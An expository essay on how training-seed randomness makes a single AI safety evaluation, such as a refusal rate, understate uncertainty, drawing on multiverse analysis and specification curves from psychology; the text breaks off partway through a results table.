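# Multiverse analysis, training seeds and the reporting of AI safety evaluations

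## What is a training seed, and how is a safety evaluation usually run?

A safety evaluation of a language model measures how often the model refuses harmful requests or gives harmful answers. Laboratories run these evaluations before they release a model, and they normally train the model once, test it and publish a rate. Training involves chance, so repeating it with the same data and settings would produce a somewhat different model, whose score is unknown. Psychologists have a related worry about results that depend on one analyst's choices, and some of them respond with multiverse analysis, which reports a result under every defensible way of analysing the data. Whether a similar practice makes sense for retrained models depends on where chance enters training and on what an ordinary evaluation measures.

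A recent case is Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a system card being the document in which a developer describes a new model and its tests. Anthropic put harmful requests to the model in seven languages and 16 policy areas, and counted the share of answers that did not help with the harm. Without the extra instructions that the company adds on its own website, the share was 94.67% (± 0.73%). Claude Opus 5, an earlier model, reached 96.34% (± 0.16%). Anthropic ran these tests of Fable 5.1 on its final snapshot, the one set of weights with which training ended. The company has since released Claude Fable 5.2, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, found no meaningful change in the new card's account of training. OpenAI has published a number of the same form for its Astra model, which refused 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, against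 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. (A jailbreak is a prompt that someone has built to get round a model's safeguards.)

### From recipe to instance

A language model is a network of numerical weights, often billions of them, that predicts the next token in a text. A token is a word or part of a word. Training happens in two stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and adjusts them, batch by batch, over a very large body of general text until the predictions are good. The resulting model can continue a text but is not yet a dependable assistant. Post-training, which is much shorter, teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests.

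Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, used models small enough to document completely. They took public models with a billion weights, pretrained on 100 billion tokens, and put each through two kinds of post-training. The first, supervised fine-tuning, trains a model to imitate example answers, which here included the safety examples. The second, direct preference optimization, uses pairs of answers and makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely.

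The *recipe* is everything a developer fixes before training (data, architecture, settings, procedure) except the seed. A *training run* is one execution of the recipe from start to finish, and an *instance* is the model it produces, with its fixed weights. Claude Fable 5.1 is an instance, and so is each of the 150 models that Chang and colleagues tested. Those models came from 25 datasets, with three pretraining seeds for each dataset and two post-training seeds for each pretrained model.

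The *seed* is a plain number. Computers usually get their random numbers from a generator, a formula that turns one starting number into a long sequence with no visible pattern, and the seed is that starting number. The same seed always gives the same sequence. In training, the sequence can settle up to three things:

- the initial weights, which are random draws, commonly from a normal distribution;
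- the order of the training examples, which matters because every batch moves the weights a little from wherever the earlier batches left them;
- dropout, if the recipe uses it, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network at each training step.

Studies differ in which of these a given seed controls. In the pretraining runs that Chang and colleagues used, one seed set both the initial weights and the data order, and there was no dropout. Their post-training seed set only the order of the examples, since post-training begins from the weights that pretraining produced. According to *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020), earlier fine-tuning research generally used one seed for both the initial weights and the data order. The paper's own experiments used a separate seed for each and covered every combination of the two.

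Changing only one of the two seeds seems to make training runs differ almost as much as changing both. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports the final loss, the prediction error that training tries to reduce, for five runs of a 300-million-weight model under each of three conditions. The standard deviation of the loss was 0.0082 when both seeds varied, 0.0076 when only the initial weights did and 0.0072 when only the data order did. With five runs per condition, these estimates are rough.

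Changing the seed can also vary less of the training process than researchers expect. In the experiments behind *Late-Layer Fusion is Enough* (2026), a study of models that handle images and text, the seed affected the initial weights and dropout but was never passed to the software that shuffles the data, so all three runs in each group used the training examples in the same order. Readers would not have known this if the methods section had said only "three seeds", but the paper discloses it and reasonably treats its standard deviations as a lower bound.

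Two training runs with the same seed may still end with different weights, because graphics processors can carry out the same arithmetic with tiny differences from one run to the next. *Between-run variance* is how much a measured behaviour differs between instances of the same recipe, whatever the source of the randomness.

### Training seeds and sampling seeds

The training seed is easy to confuse with the *sampling seed*, which affects how a finished model answers a prompt. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random, repeating this until the answer is complete. The sampling seed sets the randomness in these draws. A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to draw less probable tokens; at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. Changing the sampling seed can change the answer but not the model's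 weights, whereas changing the training seed produces a different model.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured how sampling seeds affect refusals. Larsen gave 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using five sampling seeds at each of four temperatures, so each model answered each prompt 20 times. Depending on the model, between 18% and 28% of prompts had mixed labels, meaning that the model refused on some runs and gave full or partial help on others. That range pools all four temperatures, a setting the tester chooses. At temperature 1.0 alone, about 13% to 24% of prompts had mixed labels. Even at temperature 0, 5% to 12% did, which Larsen attributes to hardware arithmetic and inconsistent labelling.

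All 70,080 of those answers came from four fixed sets of weights. Larsen measured *sampling noise*, the variation in a score that arises because one instance can answer the same prompt differently each time. A tester can average out sampling noise by collecting more answers, but no number of answers from one instance will show how another instance would behave.

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, looked at both kinds of chance. They first ran one safety test five times on the same fine-tuned model, and the score moved enough that a researcher could be "lucky" or "unlucky" on the day. Then they fine-tuned the same starting model five times with different training seeds and tested each result. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model came out with a harmfulness score of 0.73 or of 0.82, depending on the seed. (The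 score is the share of unsafe requests that the model fulfilled.)

### The steps of an ordinary evaluation

SORRY-Bench, the test Fraser and colleagues used, is typical in that it starts from a fixed list of prompts. The list has 440 unsafe instructions, ten for each of 44 kinds of harm. The tester gives the model every prompt and stores the answers. According to Larsen, testers usually collect one answer per prompt. Chang and colleagues collected 20 per prompt, at temperature 1.0.

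Next, a *judge*, which can be a model or a person, labels each answer as safe, unsafe, refusing or misaligned. When there are thousands of answers, the judge is nearly always another language model. The SORRY-Bench judge is a Mistral model that the benchmark's makers fine-tuned on 2,640 answers with human labels. Larsen's judges used a rubric with three labels, for answers that decline, give limited information with caveats, or directly comply.

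Judges make mistakes, sometimes large ones. Larsen's two judges gave the same label to 89.1% of the answers that both saw, yet the share of prompts with mixed labels for one Llama model was 32% under one judge and 27.3% under the other. Chang and colleagues found that their main judge often missed refusals when the prompt was a jailbreak. By its labels, the models failed to refuse 52.8% of the time on average, but an audit against human labels lowered the estimate to 27.8%. Adding prompts doesn't correct this kind of error, because the judge keeps making it.

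The tester then divides one count by another to get a rate, and finally adds an error bar. *Variance* measures how widely a set of numbers spreads around its average, and is calculated by averaging the squared distances from that average. The square root of the variance is the standard deviation, which is in the same units as the numbers. The *standard error* of a rate is the standard deviation the rates would have if the tester could repeat the whole evaluation many times.

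"Repeat" needs a definition, and Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the common one. Miller, a researcher at Anthropic, treats the prompts in a test as a random draw from a much larger imaginary pool of similar prompts. Repeating the evaluation then means drawing new prompts and putting them to the same model. When each answer counts as either a refusal or not, and the model refuses a share p of n prompts, the formula is

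standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n )

and the usual 95% interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the rate to 1.96 above it. The formula assumes that the prompts are independent of one another. If many of them are variants of one question, the true uncertainty is larger, in one of Miller's examples by a factor of three.

Miller also splits the variance of the rate into its two sources:

variance of the rate = (variance between prompts + average answer variance) / n

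The variance between prompts arises because some requests are harder for the model to refuse than others, and a new draw of prompts might contain more of the hard ones. The average answer variance is sampling noise. Averaging K answers to every prompt divides the sampling noise by K but does not change the variance between prompts. In an example where pass rates are spread evenly from 0% to 100% across prompts, Miller calculates that collecting two answers per prompt cuts the total variance by a third and collecting four cuts it by half. In that example, no number of answers per prompt can cut the total variance by more than two thirds.

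### What the error bar leaves out

Neither source in Miller's formula involves training. Suppose a laboratory trains one instance, gives it 1,000 harmful prompts, collects one answer to each, and counts 900 refusals. The refusal rate is 90%, with a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000), or about 0.95 percentage points, and a 95% interval of roughly 88.1% to 91.9%. With 10,000 prompts and the same refusal rate, the interval would narrow to between 89.4% and 90.6%.

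Suppose two laboratories, A and B, both get this result, and each then trains four more instances from its own recipe with new seeds. The refusal rates below are also invented.

| | Instance 1 | Instance 2 | Instance 3 | Instance 4 | Instance 5 | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory A | 90% | 90% | 89% | 91% | 90% | 0.7 points |
| Laboratory B | 90% | 84% | 93% | 87% | 91% | 3.5 points |

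At laboratory B, three of the four new instances fall outside the interval calculated from the first. That interval only estimated how instance 1 would do on other prompts of the same kind, and it did so about as well at B as at A. Before the retraining, the two laboratories held identical data, so neither could have known which row of the table it was in. The formula includes the number of prompts but not the number of instances, and no formula can estimate the spread between instances from only one. The later discussion of how many instances are enough gives versions of the formula that include the number of instances.

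Laboratory B is plausible. Chang and colleagues estimated that one instance's average failure rate on jailbreaks typically differs from the average for its dataset by 3.44 percentage points (the standard error). They had 20 answers to each of some 3,200 prompts, so sampling noise can explain very little of that difference. However, their models are tiny by current standards and failed about half the time by the judge's labels. A model that gives harmless answers 95% of the time has less room to vary, so we can't assume that the 3.44 points apply to a figure like Anthropic's.

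Still, the gap between Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 was only 1.67 points. If the ± figures are ordinary error bars, the two instances differ on prompts of this kind. But tests on one final snapshot cannot show whether a second run of the Fable 5.1 recipe would also have scored below Opus 5. Anthropic traces most of the gap to requests about illegal drugs, where the model tended to refuse and then give related practical detail, a pattern Anthropic had also seen in past releases. Because the pattern recurs across separately trained models, it seems less likely to be due to chance in one run, though how strong it would be in the next run is unknown.

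The main reason for stopping at one run is cost. Fraser and colleagues say it is why even fine-tuning experiments are usually run only once, and pretraining costs far more. Chang and colleagues cite an earlier project that pretrained ten models with 7 billion weights each. Each model took about 15,000 hours of processor time, or 20 months on a single A100 chip. Post-training costs much less, and the earlier safety studies that Chang and colleagues review all varied something late in the process: a fine-tuning seed, a sampling seed, or the last 1% of the pretraining data. To their knowledge, no earlier study had repeated the whole of pretraining and then compared which jailbreaks worked.

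## What is multiverse analysis, and what has it shown in psychology?

A *multiverse analysis* repeats a statistical analysis with every combination of the defensible choices. This is practical in psychology because rerunning an analysis on an existing data set usually takes seconds, whereas retraining a language model can take months of processor time. Sara Steegen, Francis Tuerlinckx, Andrew Gelman and Wolf Vanpaemel introduced the name in 2016, as psychologists were finding that many published results did not reappear when other teams repeated the studies.

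### Researcher degrees of freedom

Before running a statistical test on participants' answers, researchers usually have to decide which participants to leave out, how to combine questionnaire items into one score, and where to draw the line between groups. Such choices are called *researcher degrees of freedom* when they can change the result and an analyst could reasonably have made them differently. Joseph Simmons, Leif Nelson and Uri Simonsohn introduced the term in 2011.

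These choices cause particular trouble for p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the observed one if there were no real effect. By convention, psychologists call a result "statistically significant" when p is below 0.05. When there is no real effect, a single planned test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Five independent tests have about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of giving at least one false alarm, and twenty have a 64% chance. Tests on the same data overlap, so the true chance is usually lower than these figures but still above 5%.

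Running twenty tests and reporting the best one is plainly misleading. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, argued that much of the problem remains when a researcher runs only one. They distinguished four procedures, which they wrote with y for the data, T for the test and φ for the analyst's choices:

- T(y): one simple, fixed test.
- T(y; φ): one test out of many possible ones, with the choices fixed before the data come in.
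- T(y; φ(y)): one test, with choices that depend on the data, so that other data would have led to another test.
- T(y; φ_best(y)): many tests, of which the researcher reports the best. This is "fishing" or "p-hacking".

Gelman and Loken argue that most researchers run only one test but make choices about it that depend on the data. When critics point this out, researchers think they are being accused of fishing and reply, truthfully, that they ran a single analysis. But the 5% false-alarm rate holds only if they would have run the same test on any data they might have obtained. Gelman and Loken imagined a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better or worse on a mathematics test when its questions are about health care or the military. An effect only among men would fit the theory because men might be more ideological, and so would an effect only among women, who might be more sensitive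 to context. Whichever pattern appeared, the matching test would seem like the obvious one to run.

Gelman and Loken also discussed two real studies, both published in *Psychological Science* in 2013. Beall and Tracy reported that women wore red or pink more often when they were fertile, and counted days 6 to 14 of the menstrual cycle as fertile. Durante and colleagues reported effects of fertility on women's politics and religion. They counted days 7 to 14 as fertile, compared them with days 17 to 25, and excluded women on any other day. Both teams found significant results. Beall and Tracy replied that they had tested one specific hypothesis and had followed standard practice in choosing the days. Gelman and Loken accepted that Beall and Tracy had not searched the data for a significant result, but noted that the standard practice was evidently flexible, and that an effect for red alone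 or pink alone would have fit the hypothesis equally well.

Gelman and Loken defended criticising researchers for analyses they never ran. They argued that a p-value is a statement about data that never occurred, so anyone who relies on one has to accept questions about what would have happened with other data. That is right, but nobody can check what Beall and Tracy would have done with different data. A multiverse analysis avoids this problem by running the alternative analyses on the data that exist.

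### One study, hundreds of analyses

Steegen and colleagues demonstrated the method on the study by Durante and colleagues, which included 275 women in Study 1 and 502 in Study 2. Each woman answered three questions about religiosity, gave the dates of her last two periods, and picked one of four descriptions of her relationship status. Durante and colleagues had reported an *interaction*, meaning that the effect of one variable depends on another. Single women were less religious when fertile, while women in relationships were more religious when fertile. The interaction had p-values of 0.012 in Study 1 and 0.004 in Study 2.

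Steegen and colleagues first listed the choices between the raw answers and those p-values, and found five. Where possible, they took the alternatives for each choice from other papers by Durante and her collaborators, so that the original team would find it hard to call them unreasonable.

| Choice | Original option | Alternatives |
|---|---|---|
| Cycle days that count as high and low fertility | 7–14 against 17–25 | 6–14 against 17–27; 9–17 against 18–25; 8–14 against all others; 9–17 against all others |
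| How to predict the next period | From the cycle length computed from the two dates | From the cycle length the woman calls typical; from her own estimate of the date (Study 2 only) |
| Women who are "dating or involved with only one partner" | Single | In a relationship; left out |
| Women with irregular cycles | Kept | Left out if the computed length is outside 25–35 days; left out if the reported length is |
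| Women unsure of their dates | Kept | Left out |

The second step was to combine the options. Study 1 allows 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 combinations, and Study 2, which has one more way of predicting the next period, allows 5 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 270. Some combinations are inconsistent. An analyst who uses a woman's computed cycle length to decide whether to keep her in the sample should not then use her reported length to estimate where she is in her cycle, or the other way round. Each of these two inconsistencies rules out 5 × 1 × 3 × 1 × 2 = 30 combinations, which leaves 120 for Study 1 and 210 for Study 2.

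Finally, Steegen and colleagues ran the original statistical test on every resulting data set. For religiosity in Study 1, the interaction was significant in 7 of 120 analyses, or 6%. That is close to the 5% one would expect if there were no effect, and the published result was one of the seven. For religiosity in Study 2, 88 of 210 analyses were significant, or 42%. Study 2 also asked about politics, and the share of significant analyses was 8% for attitudes to economic policy, 49% for attitudes to social issues, 46% for voting preference and 57% for which candidate the women would give money to.

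A grid of all the p-values then showed where the disagreement came from. For religiosity in Study 2, the rules for excluding women made little difference, but it mattered a great deal how the analysis classified women who were "dating or involved with only one partner". Most analyses that counted them as being in a relationship found no significant result. The definition of fertile days also mattered. For voting and donations, the grid had no clear pattern, and every choice seemed able to change the result.

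Steegen and colleagues concluded that the study could not settle whether fertility affects religiosity or politics. A non-significant result can mean too little data rather than no effect, and several of the alternatives reduce the number of women in the analysis. They also concluded that researchers should "deflate" the multiverse by removing the need for arbitrary choices. A clearer question about relationships would have cut the two sets of combinations to 40 and 70, and a hormone test for ovulation would remove much of the guesswork about fertile days.

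In preregistration, researchers publish their analysis plan before they see the data, so the data cannot influence their choices. This addresses Gelman and Loken's complaint, but the plan is still only one of 120 combinations, and readers cannot tell from it how the other 119 would have come out.

### Specification curves and many-analyst studies

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2015), in *Specification Curve*, developed a similar method at about the same time and added a statistical test for the whole set of results. A *specification* is one complete way of running the analysis. The analyst lists all reasonable specifications, runs each one, and plots the estimates from smallest to largest. Under each estimate, a column of dots marks the choices that produced it, so a reader can see which choices go with high or low estimates.

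Their first example was a disputed claim that hurricanes with female names kill more people, supposedly because people take them less seriously. Four letters in the journal that published the claim had each proposed a different analysis in which the effect disappeared. Simonsohn and colleagues varied which storms to include, how to score the femininity of a name, which other variables to adjust for, which type of regression to use and what form the effect should take. The effect was significant in 37 of the 1,728 resulting specifications.

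To judge whether 37 significant specifications was a lot, they shuffled the hurricanes' names at random, which destroys any real link between names and deaths, and reran all 1,728 specifications. They did this 500 times. In 425 of the 500 shuffled data sets, at least 37 specifications were significant, so the p-value for the full set of specifications was 425/500, or 0.85.

The same test shows that a multiverse can easily look more convincing than it is. In the real data, 1,704 of the 1,728 estimates (nearly 99%) had the predicted sign, but the p-value for agreement in sign was 0.156, because the specifications share most of their data and tend to err in the same direction.

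A specification curve can also support a finding. In a field experiment, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent employers fictitious CVs under randomly assigned names, some of them distinctively Black. Simonsohn and colleagues analysed the data using 90 specifications. All 90 showed fewer replies to the Black names, 85 of them significantly, and a joint test of the whole set gave p < 0.002. The evidence was weaker for the experiment's other claim, that applicants with Black names gained less from a stronger CV. Most estimates were in the predicted direction, but only 13 of 90 were significant.

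In a *many-analyst study*, several teams receive the same data and the same question, and each analyses the data as it thinks best. *Multicurious* (Short, Breznau and colleagues, 2026), a guide to multiverse analysis for several disciplines, cites examples from social psychology, brain imaging, sociology and research on electrical brain activity. In all of them, the teams chose different analyses and reached different results, without anyone having made an obvious error. Such studies avoid one weakness of a multiverse, where a single team has to think of all the alternatives. But each team normally contributes only its preferred analysis, so most combinations of choices go untried.

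### Which analyses belong in a multiverse?

Critics have mostly attacked the list of options. Steegen and colleagues wrote that if one option is clearly the best, variation across the others is uninformative, but they offered little help in deciding when that is so. Del Giudice and Gangestad (2021), in *A Guide to the Multiverse*, tried to supply it. They asked whether the options measure the same thing equally well, whether they estimate the same effect, and whether they do so with similar precision. The answers sort each decision into one of three types:

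- *Type E* (equivalence): there is good reason to expect the options to be interchangeable. These options belong together in one multiverse.
- *Type N* (non-equivalence): there is good reason to think some options are better than others. The analyst should drop the worse ones or report them separately.
- *Type U* (uncertainty): the options may well differ, but nobody knows which is better. The analyst should explore them side by side and not pool the results.

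Mistaking Type N decisions for Type E fills the multiverse with inferior analyses, because options multiply. Five decisions with two options each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. If one option is better for each decision, only 1 of the 32 combinations (3%) uses the better option every time. With three options per decision, it is 1 in 243 (0.4%). The median of all the results then mostly reflects analyses that should not have been run.

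Del Giudice and Gangestad showed this with a simulated data set of 300 people, in which inflammation had a true direct effect on depression of 0.20 standard deviations. They combined 19 ways of measuring inflammation from four blood markers, 16 sets of *covariates* (variables the analysis holds constant) and 4 rules for extreme values, which makes 1,216 specifications. The median effect was 0.01, so an analyst who trusted it would have concluded that inflammation has no effect on depression. Only 27% of the results were significant.

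Much of the bias came from adjusting for one covariate, fatigue. In the artificial data, inflammation and depression both cause fatigue. Among equally tired people, those with little inflammation must be tired for another reason, often depression. Holding fatigue constant therefore creates a negative link between inflammation and depression, which hides the real positive one.

When Del Giudice and Gangestad applied their rules, 12 specifications remained. They pretended not to know whether fatigue belonged in the analysis, so they treated it as a Type U decision and split the specifications into two multiverses of six. Without fatigue, all six effects were significant and lay between 0.14 and 0.16, a little under 0.20 because the blood markers are imperfect. With fatigue, the effects ranged from −0.04 to 0.01.

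Del Giudice and Gangestad designed this example to make their point, and a real researcher would not know which set of six to believe. They concede that a careful reader of the full specification curve would probably have spotted the role of fatigue too. Still, a researcher who sees two small sets differ over one variable knows what to investigate next, whereas one who sees a median of 0.01 might conclude there is nothing to investigate.

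The problem also occurs in published work. Orben and Przybylski examined whether digital technology harms adolescents' well-being and concluded that any association was small. One of their well-being questionnaires had 25 items and a reliability of about 0.80, meaning that about 80% of the variation in its scores was signal and the rest noise. Their multiverse also included single items and small groups of items from such questionnaires, more than 15,000 measures in all. Del Giudice and Gangestad estimated the reliability of a single item at about 0.14. Noisy measures generally weaken an association, so a multiverse with many of them will tend to show small associations.

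A researcher classifying the decisions could declare the inconvenient options non-equivalent and end up with a multiverse as selective as a single analysis. Del Giudice and Gangestad replied that researchers must publish the reasons and evidence for each classification so that others can dispute them. Rohrer, Hullman and Gelman, in *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, were less confident. They expected Type U decisions to be common in social science, where researchers are often unsure what causes what, and thought that every team might end up with its own multiverse.

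#### Mixed estimands

An *estimand* is the exact quantity an analysis is meant to estimate. If inflammation causes pain and pain causes depression, "the effect of inflammation on depression" could mean the total effect or only the direct effect, the part that does not run through pain. An analyst estimates the total effect by leaving pain out of the covariates, and the direct effect by including it. The two estimates can differ without either being fragile, because they have different estimands.

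The sociologist Katrin Auspurg has pressed this objection hardest. In 2025 she criticised a large multiverse analysis in political science, by Ganslmeier and Vlandas, that had found results to be very unstable. According to Rohrer and colleagues, once Auspurg fixed a clear estimand, many of the models had no justification, and those models had produced much of the instability. Auspurg and Brüderl had earlier found something similar in a many-analyst study. When they excluded analyses that were plausibly answering a different question, the teams' results came much closer together.

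Simonsohn and colleagues had anticipated this difficulty, noting that adding a covariate often changes what an estimate means, while changing the rule for handling extreme values usually does not. Even so, their hurricane example varied the covariates along with the other analysis choices.

### Critique, persuasion and inference

A mixed estimand matters more for some purposes of a multiverse analysis than for others. Rohrer and colleagues, including Gelman, who had helped introduce the method, distinguished three such purposes.

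Multiverse analysis was originally meant for critique. Steegen and colleagues wanted to know what Durante's team might realistically have done with its data, so they took their analysis options from that team's other papers. Mixing estimands does no harm for this purpose. If researchers could have switched from one question to another without noticing, the choice of estimand is one more researcher degree of freedom, and a critic should include it.

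Multiverse analyses can also help persuade readers. In 2017, Rohrer used a specification curve to argue that birth order has almost no effect on a range of personality traits. For nearly all the traits, the vast majority of specifications showed no significant difference, so a sceptic could not blame the conclusion on one odd choice. This kind of argument is persuasive only if readers accept the list of analysis options. After Orben and Przybylski published their results on digital technology, Twenge and colleagues rejected some of their choices, ran their own specification curve on the same data sets, and found a substantial negative association between social media use and well-being among girls. Simonsohn and colleagues had warned in 2015 that their method would not end debates about which analyses to run.

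The most demanding purpose is *inference*, where researchers don't know the right analysis and hope to find the answer by running a multiverse. Rohrer and colleagues doubted that this can work. Thousands of regressions look rigorous, but they cannot replace a theory of what causes what, and critics will struggle to find the flaws in hundreds of analyses when each may have a different one. The paper compares the multiverse to the standard-error formula that evaluators use for refusal rates. The formula understates the uncertainty because it ignores measurement errors and missing answers, but it is still a useful baseline if nobody takes it too seriously.

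I find the argument against drawing inferences from a multiverse convincing when the multiverse mixes all types of decisions, but most of the argument doesn't seem to apply to a small multiverse built from Type E decisions.

### Current practice

The 2026 guide by Short and colleagues shows how far these criticisms have changed the method. It sets out five steps:

1. Decide which stages of the research to vary (measurement, data processing, statistical model, estimation) and which result to track.
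2. List the choices and options, remove combinations that make no sense together, and preregister what remains.
3. Run all the analyses, or a sample of them if there are too many.
4. Plot the results next to the choices that produced them.
5. Interpret the spread.

Most of the advice concerns the second step, where the guide separates *defensible* analyses from *equivalent* ones. An analysis is defensible if it could pass peer review on its own. Two analyses are equivalent if a researcher can treat them as interchangeable for a stated purpose. In a memory test, for example, a psychologist might score people by the share of correct answers, or by a measure called d′ that corrects for a tendency to say "yes". Journals publish both, so both are defensible. But the share of correct answers measures overall performance, while d′ measures how well people tell old items from new, so the two are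 not equivalent when the research question is about only one of these.

Researchers should include every defensible analysis in a multiverse if they want to know why a literature keeps producing conflicting findings, since those are the analyses that researchers actually run. If they want to test whether one particular effect is robust, they should include only equivalent analyses. The guide allows researchers to vary covariates to compare different estimands, but says they should be careful about doing so when testing the robustness of a single result, and may need separate multiverses.

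Short and colleagues also argue that a multiverse analysis still needs preregistration. Without a plan, a team can quietly drop the options that gave unwelcome results, and few readers would notice they were missing among hundreds of analyses.

### Possibilities and probabilities

In Study 2, 88 of the 210 analyses for religiosity were significant, but this does not mean that the effect has a 42% chance of being real. Hall, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey of Tasks and Visualizations in Multiverse Analysis Reports*, called this mistake the "illusion of probability". According to Rohrer and colleagues' account of the argument, turning up often in a multiverse does not make a result more likely to be correct. Some analyses may be better than others, and many are near-copies.

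For attitudes to social issues, 49% of the 210 analyses were significant. None of the 70 analyses that counted women "dating or involved with only one partner" as being in a relationship was significant, while nearly all of the 70 that counted them as single were. With the same data, the share of significant analyses would have risen to almost three quarters if Steegen and colleagues had left out the first option, and fallen to about one quarter if they had left out the second.

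Hall and colleagues recommend reading the spread of results *possibilistically*, which means treating every result of a justified analysis as a possible answer, however rarely it occurs. The multiverse then gives a range of answers without weights. The uncertainty within each analysis is still *probabilistic*. It arises because the researchers happened to recruit these 502 women and not others, and a confidence interval describes it. Short and colleagues adopt the same distinction and warn against treating the analyses as independent samples.

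In a possibilistic reading, one bad analysis can stretch the range of results as much as a good one. This reading therefore makes sense only after someone has removed the unjustified options, and it often leads to the unexciting conclusion that several answers are still possible. Rohrer and colleagues suspected that many readers and authors will keep counting significant results anyway.

Probability can still apply to a multiverse if some part of the procedure is random. In the hurricane test, the names were shuffled at random, and the p-value of 0.85 refers to those shuffles. Steegen and colleagues also suggested averaging all the p-values in a multiverse, and interpreted the average as the p-value of a hypothetical preregistered study that picks its options at random. No real study of fertility picked its options that way, whereas a retrained model differs from the first one because of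 a random draw.

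## Why do two training runs of the same recipe produce different models?

Training amplifies small differences, so a tiny change in one starting weight, or in how a processor rounds one sum, leads to quite different final weights. These differences can change the model's behavior because the training data do not fully determine it. Many sets of weights fit the data about equally well but produce different behavior on inputs that the data barely cover.

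### Small differences grow during training

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source of randomness contributes to the differences between training runs. They used a small image classifier and CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each source, they trained 100 networks, varying that source and holding the others fixed. The standard deviation of test accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 for the order of the images, 0.23 for random cropping and flipping of the images, and 0.22 for rounding differences in the processor's software library. Varying everything at once gave a standard deviation of 0.26, compared with the roughly 0.47 expected if the four contributions were independent and their variances added up.

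To find out why, Summers and Dinneen changed one weight in a network's first layer by the smallest amount a computer can represent. They altered the weight's last binary digit, a change of about 0.0000000005, and kept everything else identical. After one pass through the training images, the original and altered networks had accuracies of 25.56% and 25.74%. After three passes, they had 30.85% and 41.27%. Both finished near 90%, but when Summers and Dinneen repeated this with other weights, the final networks varied nearly as much as if every source of randomness had been present.

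Every training step computes its adjustment from the current weights, so a small difference in the weights changes all the later adjustments. In a model with a single layer, both runs still head for the same point, because the loss has only one lowest point. The loss of a deeper network has many low regions, and a small difference in the weights can decide which one a run ends up in. Once any source of randomness has changed the weights, most of the final difference between runs comes from this amplification. This would explain why, in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, changing one of the two seeds moved the loss almost as much as changing both.

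In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) studied when in training runs diverge. They copied a partly trained network, disturbed one copy, and trained both on identical batches with no other randomness. They then blended the two sets of final weights in varying proportions. If the blends perform about as well as the two networks, both networks lie in the same region of low loss; if the blends perform much worse, a "barrier" separates them. At the start of training, changing a single weight reliably produced a barrier. Disturbances 0.5% of the way through had much less effect, and halfway through, only very large ones, a tenth of the scale of the initial weights, had any effect.

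Summers and Dinneen had found a slower decline. When they held everything fixed for the first 50 of 500 passes and then introduced randomness, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as before. The two results are compatible because Summers and Dinneen let the randomness continue to the end and measured accuracy rather than barriers. Networks in the same low region can still classify individual images differently.

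Post-training should be more stable than training from scratch because it starts from pretrained weights. Kwok and colleagues found pretrained networks to be orders of magnitude more stable than newly initialised ones, but more pretraining did not always help. When they fine-tuned BERT, a language model from Google, on five language tasks, the version with the longest pretraining was the least stable on two of them. Longer pretraining also reduced stability in a more modern language model. They suspect that models can fit the pretraining data so closely that they become brittle.

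### The same seed can give a different model

When two runs share a seed, the remaining differences come from rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. In the common 32-bit format, (1 + 100,000,000) − 100,000,000 comes out as 0 because the format has too few digits to store 100,000,001 exactly, while 1 + (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) comes out as 1. A graphics processor splits a large calculation among thousands of parallel threads, and the order in which it combines their results can vary from run to run.

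In one operation that Summers and Dinneen tested, varying the order of calculations changed the output by 0.003%. Software settings can force a fixed order, which slowed the operations by about 15% in their tests. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), such settings can make training repeatable on one platform with one software release, but generally don't guarantee it across processor types or software versions. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports that models trained on different types of graphics processor can match in accuracy yet make very different predictions.

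Chang and colleagues tested whether differences in processor arithmetic matter in language-model pretraining. They pretrained one of their billion-weight models twice more with its original seed and exactly the same starting weights, so only the processors' arithmetic could differ between the two reruns. Yet the three models were barely more alike in which jailbreaks worked on them than models trained with different seeds. Fixing the seed therefore does not remove between-run variance. At best, with deterministic settings, it makes one run repeatable, but the results of other possible runs remain unknown.

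### What the training data leave open

Models with different weights can behave differently, but don't always. *Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) gives a simple example of how they can. In most photographs, birds appear in nature and cars appear in cities, so a classifier can label nearly all of them correctly from either the object or the background. A network that relies on objects and one that relies on backgrounds would get the same score on such photographs, but would label a bird in a street differently.

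This is a case of *underspecification*. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do about equally well on held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training data that the model has not seen. One of their illustrations is an epidemic. Early on, infections grow exponentially at the rate

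β − 1/D

where β is the rate at which an infected person passes on the disease and D is the number of days that person stays infectious. Early case counts reveal this difference but not β and D separately. If infections grow at a rate of 0.3 per day, then β = 1.3 with D = 1 fits the data, and so does β = 0.4 with D = 10. In the textbook model that D'Amour and colleagues used, D = 1 would mean that about 3% of the population is infected at the peak, and D = 10 would mean about 40%. A computer that fits the model by gradual adjustment arrives at one answer or the other depending on the value of D it started from, much as a network's final weights depend on its initial ones.

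In their best-known experiment, D'Amour and colleagues used 50 image classifiers that were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and differed only in their seed. They tested the classifiers on ordinary ImageNet photographs and on heavily distorted copies.

| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between networks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
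| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
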